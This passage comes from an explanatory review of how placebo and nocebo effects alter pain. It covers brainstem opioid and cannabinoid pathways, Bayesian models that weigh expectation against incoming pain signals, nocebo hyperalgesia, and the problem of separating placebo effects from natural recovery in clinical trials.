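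After this training, the placebo reduced both simple reactions to painful stimuli and behaviour that reflects how unpleasant the pain is. The relief required input to the PAG from the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortices, but not from the anterior insula, which also responds to pain. The insula result makes it less likely that silencing any cortical input would disrupt the mice enough to hide a placebo effect.

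Fluorescent sensors showed that a painful stimulus released more opioid in the PAG after training than before. To test whether this release contributed to the pain relief, the team used a form of naloxone that is inactive until light strikes it. The light let them choose where and when to block opioids, according to UC San Diego's *Neurobiologists Hack Brain Circuits Tied to Placebo Pain Relief*. Blocking them in the ventrolateral PAG reduced pain relief from both morphine and the placebo. The placebo experiment by Kimmey and colleagues did not include such a causal test.

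Training with one type of pain also reduced several others, including pain from an injury that happened after the training. This does not necessarily conflict with Chen's finding that mice lost their relief outside the box, because a treatment, unlike a box, can be given wherever the animal is. Matthew Banghart, who led the work, hopes that patients could have placebo training before surgery, but this has not been tested. The effect could also depend on the use of morphine in training, because an animal trained with an opioid may be especially likely to release its own opioids.

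### One route or two

Chen's pathway runs from the rACC through the pontine nucleus to the cerebellum, and the other runs from the prefrontal and cingulate cortices directly to the PAG. Silencing either one greatly reduced the relief, which suggests that neither is enough by itself. The simplest explanation is that they work together, but the experiments used different animals, training and kinds of pain, so each pathway could be essential only in its own setting.

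The two routes could also form a single chain. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rACC may recruit the cerebellum, which then influences the PAG. This would fit the coupling between the rACC and PAG in human scans without requiring a direct connection to produce all of it. In support of this, enkephalin rose in the PAG of Kimmey's mice, which had learned a very similar two-chamber task. But nobody has shown that the cerebellum drives the PAG during placebo relief. Recording opioid release in the PAG while silencing the pontine route would test this. If the release stopped, the PAG would lie further along the same path, and if it continued, the two routes would be at least partly independent.

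In either case the expectation would reach the hardwired pain circuit as a learned input from the cortex, which Byrnes's model allows.

### Placebo relief without opioids

Naloxone does not block all placebo relief. Martina Amanzio and Fabrizio Benedetti (1999), in *Neuropharmacological Dissection of Placebo Analgesia*, gave volunteers with tourniquet pain either morphine or ketorolac, a painkiller that does not act on opioid receptors. They later replaced the drug with an inert injection. Naloxone completely blocked the placebo relief in volunteers who had received morphine. In those who had received ketorolac, it blocked part of the relief if the researchers had also told them to expect a painkiller, and none of it otherwise. Naloxone completely blocked the relief produced by verbal suggestion alone.

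It seems, then, that the body can learn to imitate a particular drug, while an explicit expectation of relief releases opioids. In 2011 Benedetti and colleagues found that non-opioid placebo relief depended on the CB1 receptor, which responds to the brain's own cannabinoids. Blocking the receptor with rimonabant abolished the placebo relief that followed earlier doses of ketorolac but did not affect the placebo relief that followed earlier doses of morphine.

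The rule has exceptions. Gabapentin is not an opioid, but the relief that persisted in Neyama's rats after gabapentin treatment depended on neurons with µ-opioid receptors. Chen's mice were trained with a cooler floor instead of a drug, and naloxone still abolished their relief. Perhaps these animals also expected relief, in addition to whatever the drug or the floor had conditioned, but they cannot report their expectations.

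Imaging has raised the same question about the PAG. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* (Henderson, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reviews animal evidence that stimulating the ventrolateral PAG relieves pain through opioids, while stimulating the lateral PAG does so through cannabinoids acting on CB1 receptors. When the University of Sydney team scanned 93 people during placebo relief, the activity was in the lateral part, so the researchers suspect that cannabinoids produce the relief. Their evidence is indirect, because a scan shows where activity changes but not which transmitter is involved.

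Eippert's volunteers also received heat on the skin and secret training with a cream, but naloxone removed most of their relief. Both findings could be right if naloxone acts outside the PAG. For example, opioids in the prefrontal cortex might release its output, as in Neyama's rats, and that output might then activate a cannabinoid circuit in the lateral PAG. Giving naloxone or a CB1 blocker during a high-resolution scan would help settle this.

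Most of the human evidence comes from healthy volunteers with brief pain, and it may not apply to patients. In a study of people with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread chronic pain, naloxone did not block placebo relief, perhaps because these patients rely more on non-opioid mechanisms. Harris and colleagues (2007) had found with PET that people with fibromyalgia have fewer µ-opioid receptors available in several brain regions, which would leave naloxone with less to block.

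## Combining expectation with incoming pain signals as Bayesian inference

The pathways from the cortex to the brainstem explain how an expectation could reduce pain, but not by how much. One influential proposal is that the brain treats an expectation as evidence. The signal from the skin is noisy and the expectation may be wrong, so the brain combines them into one estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Combining evidence this way is called Bayesian inference. The proposal predicts who should get the most relief from a placebo, and it helps to explain why false expectations can last.

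### Weighing an expectation against a signal

The prior is what a person expects before the stimulus arrives. The likelihood describes how well each possible level of pain would explain the incoming signal. Multiplying the two (and rescaling) gives the posterior, an updated estimate, which in this theory is the pain the person feels. Each of these covers a range of values, and precision measures how narrow the range is, calculated as the inverse of the variance, or 1/SD², where SD is the standard deviation.

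If the prior and likelihood are both normal distributions (bell curves), the posterior is too, and its mean is a weighted average:

pain = *w* × expectation + (1 − *w*) × signal

*w* = precision of expectation ÷ (precision of expectation + precision of signal)

Suppose heat produces a signal of 60 on a 100-point scale, with an SD of 10, and someone who trusts a placebo cream expects 30. If the expectation also has an SD of 10, the two precisions are equal, *w* is 0.5 and the pain is 45. If the expectation has an SD of 20, its precision is a quarter of the signal's, so *w* falls to 0.2 and the pain is 54. The less certain expectation reduces pain by 6 points instead of 15, even though the expected pain is the same.

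If the brain averaged expectation and incoming pain signals with fixed weights, an expectation would give the same relief however certain it was. To support the Bayesian theory, experiments therefore have to show that relief depends on the certainty of an expectation as well as its content.

### Reliable and unreliable treatments

Grahl, Onat and Büchel (2018), in *The periaqueductal gray and Bayesian integration in placebo analgesia*, tested this in 62 healthy men. They told the men that electrical nerve stimulation would relieve pain, attached electrodes to the forearm but left the device switched off. During training, the untreated heat was at a level each man would rate about 70 out of 100, and the "treated" heat averaged about 30. The treated heat was constant for half the men and varied around the same average for the others, so the treatment seemed less dependable to them. In the test,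 all the heat was at a level of 50.

The sham treatment lowered pain ratings by 6.95 points in the men who had experienced constant relief and by 1.16 points in those who had experienced variable relief. But this comparison included only a subset of 49 men, whom Grahl and colleagues selected because their ratings in training were as steady, or as variable, as their group was supposed to make them. They took the cut-offs from a separate sample and did not look at the test results when choosing, so they could not have picked men to fit the result. Still, the selection removed erratic raters from the constant group and steady raters from the variable group. The groups may therefore have differed in how carefully the men rated pain, as well as in what they had learned.

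The other analyses used all 62 men. The researchers treated each man's ratings of heat with the treatment during training as his prior, and his ratings of heat without it during the test as his likelihood. They used these to predict his placebo effect, and the predictions correlated with the observed effects at 0.44. They also compared the model with an alternative in which the training had taught the men nothing about the treatment. The comparison strongly favored the Bayesian model, with an estimated probability of 0.913 against 0.087, although for 24 of the men neither model was clearly better.

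The model comparison is weaker support for precision weighting than it seems, because the alternative model also weighted its prior by precision and differed in which prior it used. The comparison therefore shows only that the men learned from training, not that precision weighting beats a fixed average. Relief was greater in men whose expectations were precise relative to the signal, which is more relevant evidence, but that correlation was only 0.31.

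Brain scans taken during the test showed more PAG activity in the men whose expectations were less precise, and who therefore tended to get less relief. That is surprising, because in Eippert's experiment the placebo increased PAG activity. One possible explanation is that the PAG can increase pain as well as reduce it, and a scan does not show which it is doing.

### Control and confidence

Some studies have found that having control over pain reduces it, while others have found that control increases pain or makes no difference. Habermann and Büchel (2025), in *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations*, argue that control acts like a more precise expectation. They tested 54 people and then another 59 in a scanner. In some runs, participants chose whether the next heat stimulus would be low, medium or high. In others, a computer chose and told them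 the level, and in the rest they did not know the level in advance.

In the scanner group, low heat received an average rating of 18.5 when its level was unknown, 12.2 when the computer announced it and 9.4 when the participants chose it. High heat showed the opposite pattern, with ratings of 65.6, 67.2 and 68.7. This fits the theory, because someone who doesn't know what is coming can only expect something in between, which pulls both ratings towards the middle. Choosing the level also made high heat slightly more painful.

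Ratings of the same heat varied least when people had chosen it, and a model in which control changed precision fitted better than one in which it changed the expected level. PAG activity was again lowest when expectations were most precise. However, the difference between chosen and announced heat was clear only in the scanner group. The basic formula can't explain that difference either, because when the signal and the expectation are both 70, their weighted average is 70 whatever the weights. Habermann and Büchel reply that pain is bounded by the pain threshold and the most a person can tolerate, and that near these limits a change in precision can also move the average. A simpler possibility is that people who have just chosen "high" feel they should give a high rating.

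Another approach is to ask people how sure they are of their expectations. Camerone, Tosi and Romano (2025), in *The role of pain expectancy and its confidence in placebo hypoalgesia*, told 60 volunteers that a sham device would reduce, increase or not affect the pain of electric shocks. Before each shock, the volunteers rated how much pain they expected and how confident they were. As the theory predicts, expected and felt pain were more closely related when confidence was high. But the effect was very small, and a formal comparison favoured a model without it by about 9 to 1.

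Camerone and colleagues found much stronger evidence that confident expectations were closer to the pain people then felt. But every shock had the same strength, so volunteers who had learned what the shocks felt like would have been both more accurate and more confident, even if confidence had no effect on pain. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not establish causation.

In a larger experiment, expectations influenced pain more when they were less precise, the reverse of what the formula predicts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic expectation strength and precision shape human pain perception*, gave 72 people painful laser pulses after cues that were right 75% of the time. They calculated each person's changing expectation from recent pulses, and its precision from how steady it had been. Steadiness over recent trials may be a poor measure of how certain someone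 feels, which could explain the conflict with Camerone's result. But until researchers agree on how to measure precision, they could make almost any result fit the theory.

### Expecting milder heat and expecting a treatment to work

A dental patient may expect an injection to hurt only a little, which is an expectation about the stimulus, and may also expect the anaesthetic in it to work, which is an expectation about a treatment. *Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain* (Necka, Akintola and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of expectation in the same 40 volunteers.

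One sound signalled strong heat and another signalled mild heat. On half the test trials, the researchers secretly gave medium heat instead. Volunteers rated this heat 4.34 on a 10-point scale after the strong-heat sound and 2.87 after the mild-heat sound, a large effect (*d* = 0.85, where *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations). The sounds also changed the Neurologic Pain Signature, a brain-imaging pattern trained to track pain caused by harmful stimulation.

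For the treatment, the volunteers received a placebo cream and the usual training with secretly lowered heat. They came to expect relief, rating the cream's likely effectiveness at 7.2 out of 10. Yet when the researchers tested the cream without the sounds, the group as a whole showed no placebo effect. Twenty-one people felt less pain with the cream and 19 felt more. When the researchers combined the two, the cream reduced the sounds' influence.

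The Bayesian theory could explain why the sounds worked better. Each sound predicted a particular level of heat, whereas the cream led participants to expect only less pain than they would otherwise have felt. Because the heat varied from trial to trial, the cream may have produced a vaguer expectation about any one burst. The study didn't measure confidence, so this is a guess. Four training trials with the cream may also have been too few. Necka and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of expectation use different brain mechanisms. If so, results from cues, which make up much of the evidence for the Bayesian theory, may not apply to placebo treatments.

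### Why a false expectation can last

One worry about Byrnes's model was that a false belief might alter the very signal that ought to correct it. The weighted average makes it possible to calculate how serious this is. Let *s* be the signal, *e* the expectation and *p* the felt pain, so that

*p* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *we*

If the expectation moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the felt pain after each trial, it changes by *a*(*p* − *e*), which equals *a*(1 − *w*)(*s* − *e*). The error, or gap between expectation and signal, therefore shrinks by a fraction *a*(1 − *w*) on each trial.

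If the signal is 60 and the expectation is 30, with *a* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.9, the person feels a pain of 33. This seems to confirm the expectation, which rises only to 30.3. The gap between expectation and signal shrinks by 1% per trial and takes about 69 trials to halve. If the expectation had no influence on pain (*w* = 0), halving the gap would take about seven trials.

The false expectation lasts much longer but still fades, unless the signal has no weight or the person stops learning. Byrnes's supervisory signal mixes a prediction with ground truth in the same way, although his *w* is the weight on ground truth. The calculation assumes that *w* is constant. If apparent confirmation also made the person more certain, *w* would rise and the correction would be even slower.

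Expectations can also bias how people learn about pain. *Behavioural and neural evidence for self-reinforcing expectancy effects on pain* (Jepma, Koban and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on this. As *Hacking the Predictive Mind* describes, participants first learned to associate abstract shapes with drawings of thermometers showing high or low temperatures. They then received real heat, which was the same whichever shape came before it. The shapes changed how much pain participants felt, and participants also learned more from outcomes that fitted their expectations. In the University of Amsterdam's *Expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (2018), Jepma gives the example of a patient who expects walking to hurt after surgery. If it doesn't hurt, the patient may dismiss this as a coincidence rather than see it as a sign of recovery.

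Biased learning can keep an expectation wrong no matter how many trials follow. Suppose a cue leads someone to expect low pain, but the pain signal that follows is equally likely to be 50 or 70. If the person's learning rate is 0.2 when pain is lower than expected and 0.05 when it is higher, the expectation will settle around 54 instead of at the true average of 60. At 54, the signal of 70 is four times as far away as the signal of 50, but the person learns from it at a quarter of the rate, so the steps up and down cancel out. The value of *w* determines how much this false expectation changes the pain, but doesn't affect where the expectation settles.

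Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, also argue that altered perception slows unlearning, but that biased learning is needed to stop it. They showed 111 people sets of dots that supposedly represented other participants' pain ratings. The dots were random and did not predict the heat, but people still reported more pain after high ratings than after low ones. The effect shrank a little over three days but remained substantial, and people learned more from outcomes that agreed with the dots.

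This is good evidence that a useless cue can keep influencing pain ratings, but it is less clear that participants held a single false belief throughout. Anyone who believed the cover story had reason to trust each set of dots, because it looked like new information about the next stimulus. People can also stop trusting a cue. The modelling study *Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception* found that participants revised what a cue meant from trial to trial, even though the experimenters had told them it was always truthful. Chen's mice also lost their relief within a minute on a hot floor.

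Placebo relief can recur for weeks. Crawford, Boorman and colleagues (2026), in *Placebo analgesia persistence*, tested 30 people with a placebo cream in five sessions, two weeks apart. Fourteen people had significant relief in at least four sessions, nine in at most one, and seven in two or three. The first session's result matched the final classification for 21 of the 30, but this overstates its predictive value because the first session also counted towards the classification. More importantly, the researchers repeated the training with secretly lowered heat at every session. The experiment shows that some people respond reliably to renewed evidence that a cream works, but it doesn't test whether their belief would survive evidence that the cream does nothing.

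### A prediction that averaging does not make

A theory with adjustable priors and precisions can fit many results after the fact, so Anchisi and Zanon (2015), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Sensory and Cognitive Integration in Pain Perception*, looked for a prediction that would be surprising if the theory were wrong. They trained 31 volunteers with strong and weak electric shocks, which should have given their expectations two peaks. They then gave medium shocks with a neutral cue. If the brain simply averaged the expected levels and the signal, the ratings would fall in the middle. In their model, the brain instead chooses the single most probable level, which is usually near one of the peaks.

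The ratings did tend to form two clusters, which were clearer in people with larger placebo effects. The evidence moderately favoured two clusters over one, by a ratio of about 4 to 1. The volunteers might also have learned to sort shocks into "strong" and "weak" and then rated the medium ones accordingly. In Habermann and Büchel's experiment, by contrast, uncertainty pulled ratings towards the middle. Both results could be correct, because Habermann and Büchel's participants regularly received medium heat and had reason to expect it. The predicted ratings depend heavily on the shape of the prior, so researchers should measure or specify it before they see the test results.

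The formula gives more weight to an expectation when the pain signal is less precise, so people whose pain varies more should get more placebo relief. But in the first session of the experiment by Crawford and colleagues, people who rated untreated heat more erratically during training got less relief. Perhaps erratic pain also made it harder for them to learn a precise expectation. To separate these effects, experimenters would have to vary the precision of the expectation and of the signal independently.

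### Perception, judgement and the brain

Every experiment here relied on ratings, which can change even if the pain does not. Someone who feels a pain of 60 but lets the cue lower their rating to 45 would produce the same weighted average as someone who feels 45. Anchisi and Zanon leave open whether a bias in classifying pain is part of pain modulation or comes afterwards.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect that judgement contributes to the effect. Their false ratings also changed how much pain people thought a stranger in a video was feeling, and how much effort a mental puzzle seemed to take. People strongly influenced by the dots in one task tended to be influenced in the others. Neither the video nor the puzzle involves a nociceptive signal, so a gate in the spinal cord can't explain the effect in those tasks. A general habit of adjusting judgements towards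 other people's opinions could explain some of the effect in all three tasks. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because cues have also changed bodily responses and the Neurologic Pain Signature.

Even if expectations change pain itself, a good fit does not show where this happens. The descending pathway could weaken the signal in the spinal cord, or the signal could reach the cortex intact and combine with the expectation there. The formula gives 45 in either case, so we cannot use it to tell whether expectations alter the evidence that reaches Byrnes's hardwired circuits.

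Grahl and colleagues conclude that the brainstem already combines expectation with incoming pain signals. In their scans, PAG activity varied with the precision of the expectation, but we would expect the same if the cortex did the calculation and sent the result down. Repeating their experiment with naloxone would be a better test. If the opioid pathway applies the weighting, blocking it with naloxone should remove most of the extra relief that a precise expectation brings.

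## Nocebo effects: how expecting pain makes it worse

The brainstem pathway that weakens pain signals can also strengthen them, so expectation should be able to increase pain as well as relieve it. A nocebo effect is a worsening caused by negative expectation or learning, and nocebo hyperalgesia is the extra pain it produces. In the brainstem, this may be placebo relief in reverse, but the chemistry is partly different and the effect is often stronger than placebo relief.

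### Warnings, experience and other people's pain

Warning someone about pain is the simplest way to produce a nocebo effect. *The Nocebo Effect* (Colloca, 2023) describes an early study of lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from the lower spine. Seven of the 15 patients told to expect a headache got one, compared with none of the 13 who weren't warned. The study was very small, and patients warned about headaches may be more likely to report them. Warnings also don't always have a clear effect. The review *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* includes an acupuncture trial in which an intense briefing about side effects increased reports of them by 31%, but the margin of error ran from a 6% decrease to an 82% increase.

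In conditioning, experimenters repeatedly pair a cue with strong pain, then present the same cue with moderate pain. Colloca's group found that a warning alone increased the pain of weak electric shocks as much as a warning plus conditioning did. Some volunteers who expected pain felt a barely detectable pulse as painful. Placebo relief, by contrast, was stronger when volunteers had already experienced relief.

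People can also learn by watching others. *How Negative Experience Influences the Brain* (Thomaidou, Peerdeman and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which volunteers saw faces paired with another person's high or low pain. The faces later changed how much heat hurt the volunteers, even when the volunteers were not aware of seeing them. This makes it less likely that they were simply giving the ratings they thought the experimenters wanted.

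### Separating the added pain from the stress

A warning of pain also causes anxiety, which might be what makes the pain worse. Fabrizio Benedetti, Amanzio and colleagues (1997) used drugs to investigate this in *Blockade of nocebo hyperalgesia by the cholecystokinin antagonist proglumide*. They studied patients with mild pain after surgery who had agreed to let the pain increase for half an hour. *The Magnitude of Nocebo Effects in Pain* (2014), a meta-analysis, gives the sample as 36 people who had had chest operations. The patients received an injection of salt water and were told that it would increase their pain, which it did. Adding 0.5 or 5 mg of proglumide, the cholecystokinin blocker that increases placebo relief, prevented the increase, but 0.05 mg did not.

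Cholecystokinin counteracts opioids, but it seems to increase pain by some other means. If proglumide had worked by leaving the patients' own opioids free to relieve pain, naloxone should have brought the added pain back, but even a 10 mg dose did not.

The group's next experiment, reported in *The biochemical and neuroendocrine bases of the hyperalgesic nocebo effect* (2006), caused arm pain in healthy volunteers by restricting blood flow. Three groups took an inert pill they believed would increase pain. One of these also received proglumide, another received the anti-anxiety drug diazepam, and the third received salt water. A fourth group received salt water and no pill.

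Volunteers who took the pill without an active drug felt more pain and had higher levels of two stress hormones, cortisol and the pituitary hormone that triggers its release. Diazepam prevented both the added pain and the hormone increase, while proglumide prevented only the added pain. Neither drug reduced the original arm pain, so they weren't acting as ordinary painkillers.

The simplest explanation is that the warning causes anxiety, which has two separate effects. It triggers the release of stress hormones, which the hypothalamus controls, and it increases pain through a process that depends on cholecystokinin. Diazepam reduces the anxiety itself, whereas proglumide blocks only the effect on pain, so the rise in hormones is not enough to increase pain. The experiment can't show whether the rise in hormones is necessary, because neither drug blocked the hormones alone.

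The hormone result also shows that words can trigger an innate reaction as well as change a pain rating. In Byrnes's model, the hypothalamus would be acting on a learned prediction of harm, without any extra injury. However, Thomaidou and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of nocebo hyperalgesia and found inconsistent evidence about the role of cortisol and few attempts to replicate any result.

### From the price of a cream to the spinal cord

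In *Interactions between brain and spinal cord mediate value effects in nocebo hyperalgesia*, Tinnermann, Geuter and colleagues (2017) studied an expectation that people had not learned from a simple pairing of cue and pain. According to Discover's *Expensive Meds Can Hurt...Literally*, they told 49 people that an anti-itch cream could make skin more sensitive to pain. Half got it in expensive-looking packaging and half in cheap-looking packaging, but the cream was the same and contained no active ingredient. When the researchers heated the treated skin, people with the "expensive" cream reported a larger increase in pain, and their nocebo effect grew over time. The researchers think people took a high price to mean a more potent drug, and so expected stronger side effects.

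The team scanned the cortex, brainstem and spinal cord at the same time. Activity in the prefrontal cortex statistically accounted for the effect of price on pain, and price also changed the coupling between prefrontal areas, the brainstem and the spinal cord. According to Colloca, activity fell in the rACC and rose in the PAG and spinal cord. A belief about price apparently affected the incoming signal, the earliest of the four stages. But these are correlations in two groups of about 25, and nobody blocked the pathway to see whether the added pain disappeared.

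*Brainstem Mechanisms of Pain Modulation* (Crawford, Mills and colleagues, 2021) compared placebo and nocebo effects in the same people, using a high-resolution scanner. The volunteers received three creams that supposedly had different effects but were all Vaseline. *Brainstem pathway modulates pain in placebo effect* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that stronger placebo relief was associated with more activity in the RVM and less in the PAG, while the nocebo effect showed the opposite pattern.

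This suggests that one circuit can either increase or decrease pain. It isn't fully consistent with Eippert's experiment, in which a placebo increased activity in both regions. Less RVM activity during a nocebo effect could mean that the pain-inhibiting OFF cells had stopped firing, but this is a guess, because a scan can't distinguish them from ON cells.

### Which part of the forebrain starts it?

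In *Forebrain networks driving brainstem pain modulatory circuits during nocebo hyperalgesia in healthy humans*, Crawford, Yang and colleagues (2025) reexamined the nocebo scans to look for the source of the brainstem changes. The 25 volunteers had believed that one cream contained capsaicin. The researchers had dyed it red and secretly paired it with hotter stimuli during training. In the test, both creams got the same heat. Fourteen people rated it 57 out of 100 on average with the red cream and 39 with the control cream. The other 11 showed no significant difference, although they too had expected the red cream to hurt more, so consciously expecting more pain was evidently not enough to cause it.

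The test always used the control cream first, so anyone whose skin became more sensitive with repeated heat would have looked like a nocebo responder.

In the responders, the "capsaicin" increased activity in regions including the amygdala, the thalamus and the anterior insula. The researchers also used a model to estimate the direction of influence between regions, and concluded that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex drives the PAG in nocebo effects, whereas the anterior cingulate drives it in placebo relief. But in the model, the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the PAG influenced each other, and responders differed from non-responders almost as much in the upward influence, from the PAG to the cortex (*d* = 1.30), as in the downward one (*d* = 1.42). During the heat itself, the largest difference was in the PAG's influence on the thalamus, which is also upward.

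Colloca cites an experiment that gives better evidence that this part of the cortex matters, because it changed the region's activity. A weak electrical current applied over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex reduced nocebo responses. The connection in the model is on the left side, so the experiment supports a role for the region but doesn't confirm the exact pathway.

### Is the nocebo effect stronger?

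Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects in healthy individuals*, compared the two effects in 104 volunteers. They told the volunteers that a nerve stimulator could reduce pain, increase it or leave it unchanged, depending on its frequency. A green, red or yellow cross showed which effect to expect. The stimulator produced a noticeable but painless sensation and had no real effect on pain.

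During training, the researchers secretly set the heat to a level each person would rate 40 out of 100 after the green cross, 80 after the red and 60 after the yellow. In the test that followed, all the heat was at 60. Ninety-eight people repeated the test a week later without more training. The changes in pain, in points on the 100-point scale, were:

| Test | Placebo: reduction in pain | Nocebo: increase in pain |
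|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 4.2 (*d* = 0.38) | 11.3 (*d* = 1.46) |
| Day 8 | 4.6 (*d* = 0.61) | 8.9 (*d* = 1.09) |

The nocebo effect was clearly larger than the placebo effect on both days. Calling it "more persistent" is harder to justify, because it shrank by about a fifth over the week while the placebo effect did not change significantly.

Part of the difference came from the training. The hotter stimuli felt 33 points worse than the control heat, but the cooler ones felt only 23 points better, even though the researchers had set both to be equally far from the control. On day 1, the nocebo effect was 34% as large as the difference people had felt in training, and the placebo effect was 18% as large, so the red cross still had nearly twice the influence of the green one. The nocebo effect also remained stronger when Kunkel and colleagues statistically adjusted for the unequal training, though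 the evidence for this was weaker on day 8. Precision weighting alone doesn't obviously predict this gap, since both crosses were equally reliable during training.

Kunkel and colleagues suggest that evolution favoured a "better safe than sorry" strategy. If ignoring a real injury does an animal nine times as much harm as guarding against one that isn't there, guarding is the better choice whenever the chance of injury is above 10%. An animal that follows this rule will often guard against injuries it doesn't have. A nervous system built this way would give more weight to a warning than to a promise of relief. The argument is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the harm from missing a threat, and other explanations fit too. For example, a warning may draw more attention to the pain, or cause anxiety of the kind that diazepam blocked in Benedetti's volunteers.

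The volunteers' stated expectations do not explain the difference. After training, they expected more relief from the green cross than worsening from the red, and neither expectation predicted the size of the effect. On day 1, people with larger placebo effects tended to have larger nocebo effects (correlation 0.34), but by day 8 the correlation had vanished. This is some evidence that different processes maintain the two effects, even if both use the same brainstem circuit.

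### Expectation against a real painkiller

Expectation can also change the benefit of an active drug. Bingel and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of treatment expectation on drug efficacy*, gave volunteers remifentanil, a potent opioid, while applying painful heat. Greenfield explains in *Ya Gotta Believe* that the infusion was continuous, so the researchers could change what people believed about the drug without stopping it. When volunteers expected relief, the drug's benefit was twice as large as when they had no particular expectation. The benefit disappeared when they believed the infusion had stopped. Activity in brain regions that track the intensity of pain changed in line with their pain ratings. Positive expectation also involved the brain's pain control system, whereas negative expectation involved the hippocampus.

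Colloca describes a similar result in patients recovering from surgery. When a computer-controlled pump stopped their morphine, pain rose abruptly in those who were told, but not in those who weren't. This could simply be the loss of a placebo effect, because patients who know they are getting morphine expect relief. That wouldn't fully explain Bingel's result, because her volunteers also lost the benefit they got from the drug without any expectation.

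A negative expectation may have interfered with the remifentanil's action, or the drug may have kept working while the expectation added about as much pain as the drug removed. Cholecystokinin could be involved in either case.

### What new learning can undo

If people can learn a nocebo effect, further learning might remove it. Rubanets, Łaska and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal modeling, counterconditioning, and operant conditioning are effective in nocebo hyperalgesia attenuation*, tested three ways of doing this in 168 healthy volunteers and analysed data from 165. The volunteers wore a nerve stimulator that was switched off. For most of them, the researchers gave strong electric shocks when a screen showed the device as on and weak shocks when it showed the device as off. They gave no warning that the device would increase pain.

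The resulting nocebo effect was very small. On a scale from 0 to 10, the trained volunteers' ratings differed between "on" and "off" by 0.19 points more than the control groups' ratings did (*d* = 0.30). This is equivalent to about 2 points on Kunkel's scale, where the nocebo effect was 11 points. The result also depended on excluding three outliers.

The researchers then focused on the 63 trained volunteers who had shown some increase in pain. For one group, they reversed the pairing, so the shocks were now weaker with the device on. Another group saw made-up ratings suggesting that other people felt less pain with the device on. A third received moderate shocks and was told "Good!" for low ratings with the device on and "Wrong! Too high" for high ones. After 48 shocks, all three groups had a much smaller nocebo effect, and the methods did not differ significantly in effectiveness.

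People chosen because they have just shown an effect will probably show a smaller one later, since some of them will have scored high by chance. The researchers chose responders from the control groups in the same way, and it is reassuring that these responders' ratings did not fall significantly. But the control responders had started with a smaller difference, so their ratings had less room to fall.

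Stress seemed to matter little here, as neither stress ratings nor anxiety scores correlated with the size of the nocebo effect. That needn't contradict Benedetti, whose volunteers had received an explicit warning. The improvement in the group that got feedback is the hardest result to interpret, because many of these volunteers said afterwards that they had deliberately adjusted their ratings to match the feedback. They may have learned to report less pain without feeling any less.

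## How large placebo effects are and which stage of pain they change

Patients in medical trials, like the volunteers whom Rubanets and colleagues praised for low ratings, may report less pain than they feel. Many would also have improved without a placebo. Researchers have to separate both from the placebo effect before they can say how large that effect is or which stage of pain it changes.

### Improvement that the placebo does not cause

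The placebo response is all the improvement that follows a placebo, while the placebo effect is only the part caused by expectation, learning and the treatment context. To tell them apart, a trial needs a group that gets no treatment.

Suppose researchers recruit 300 people who rate their back pain at 60 or more out of 100, and assign them at random to a drug, a placebo or nothing. Each group starts with an average pain of 70. A month later the average is 45 with the drug, 54 with the placebo and 60 with nothing. The placebo response is 16 points, but pain also falls by 10 points in the untreated group. The placebo effect therefore seems to be 6 points, and the drug adds another 9.

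Part of the 10-point fall comes from natural recovery, since some backs heal within a month. The rest comes from a statistical effect called regression to the mean. Back pain comes and goes, and people could join the trial only when theirs was bad. Someone whose pain averages 55 might join on a day when it is 70 and be back at 55 a month later without any healing.

Even 6 points may overstate the placebo effect, because the untreated patients know they are getting nothing. If disappointment adds 2 points to their ratings, and a wish to please the doctor takes 2 points off the ratings in the placebo group, the true placebo effect is only 2 points.

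*Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) analysed 37 trials that compared no treatment, a placebo and an active treatment. Patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations without treatment, 0.44 with a placebo and 1.01 with an active treatment. So more than half of the improvement seen with a placebo also happened without one. In acute pain, untreated patients did slightly better than those given a placebo, although this result comes from five small trials.

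Krogsbøll and colleagues also searched the medical journal BMJ for the phrase "placebo effect" and found that 90% of the articles used it to mean the whole response. Henry Beecher, who studied the wounded soldiers, made the same mistake in *The Powerful Placebo* (1955), according to *Placebos in clinical care*. This mistake can also change which placebos seem to work. An earlier review of back pain looked at placebo groups alone and concluded that sham lasers and sham drugs helped. *Placebo effects in low back pain* compared placebo groups with untreated ones and found effects for sham acupuncture and sham manipulation instead.

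### Placebo against no treatment

Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche compared placebos with no treatment in *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They had data from 202 trials of 60 conditions, from searches up to 2008. Where trials measured symptoms on a scale, the overall standardized mean difference (SMD) was −0.23; a negative value means the placebo group did better. The SMD was −0.26 for outcomes that patients reported and −0.13 for those that observers reported.

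For pain the SMD was −0.28. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, that is a little under 6 points. But the results varied widely. The combined SMD was −0.68 in four acupuncture trials by an overlapping group of researchers and −0.13 in three other pain trials.

Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche considered only 16 of the 202 trials to have a low risk of bias. Small trials found larger effects than big ones, which made them doubt whether the results should be pooled at all. They concluded that placebos do not have important clinical effects in general, but can influence what patients report, especially about pain and nausea. It is difficult to distinguish this influence from biased reporting. More recent trials haven't changed these conclusions much. In *Placebo analgesia in physical and psychological interventions*, Hohenschurz-Schmidt (2023) found 17 trials of pain treatments with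 an untreated group, and the short-term placebo effect was 0.21.

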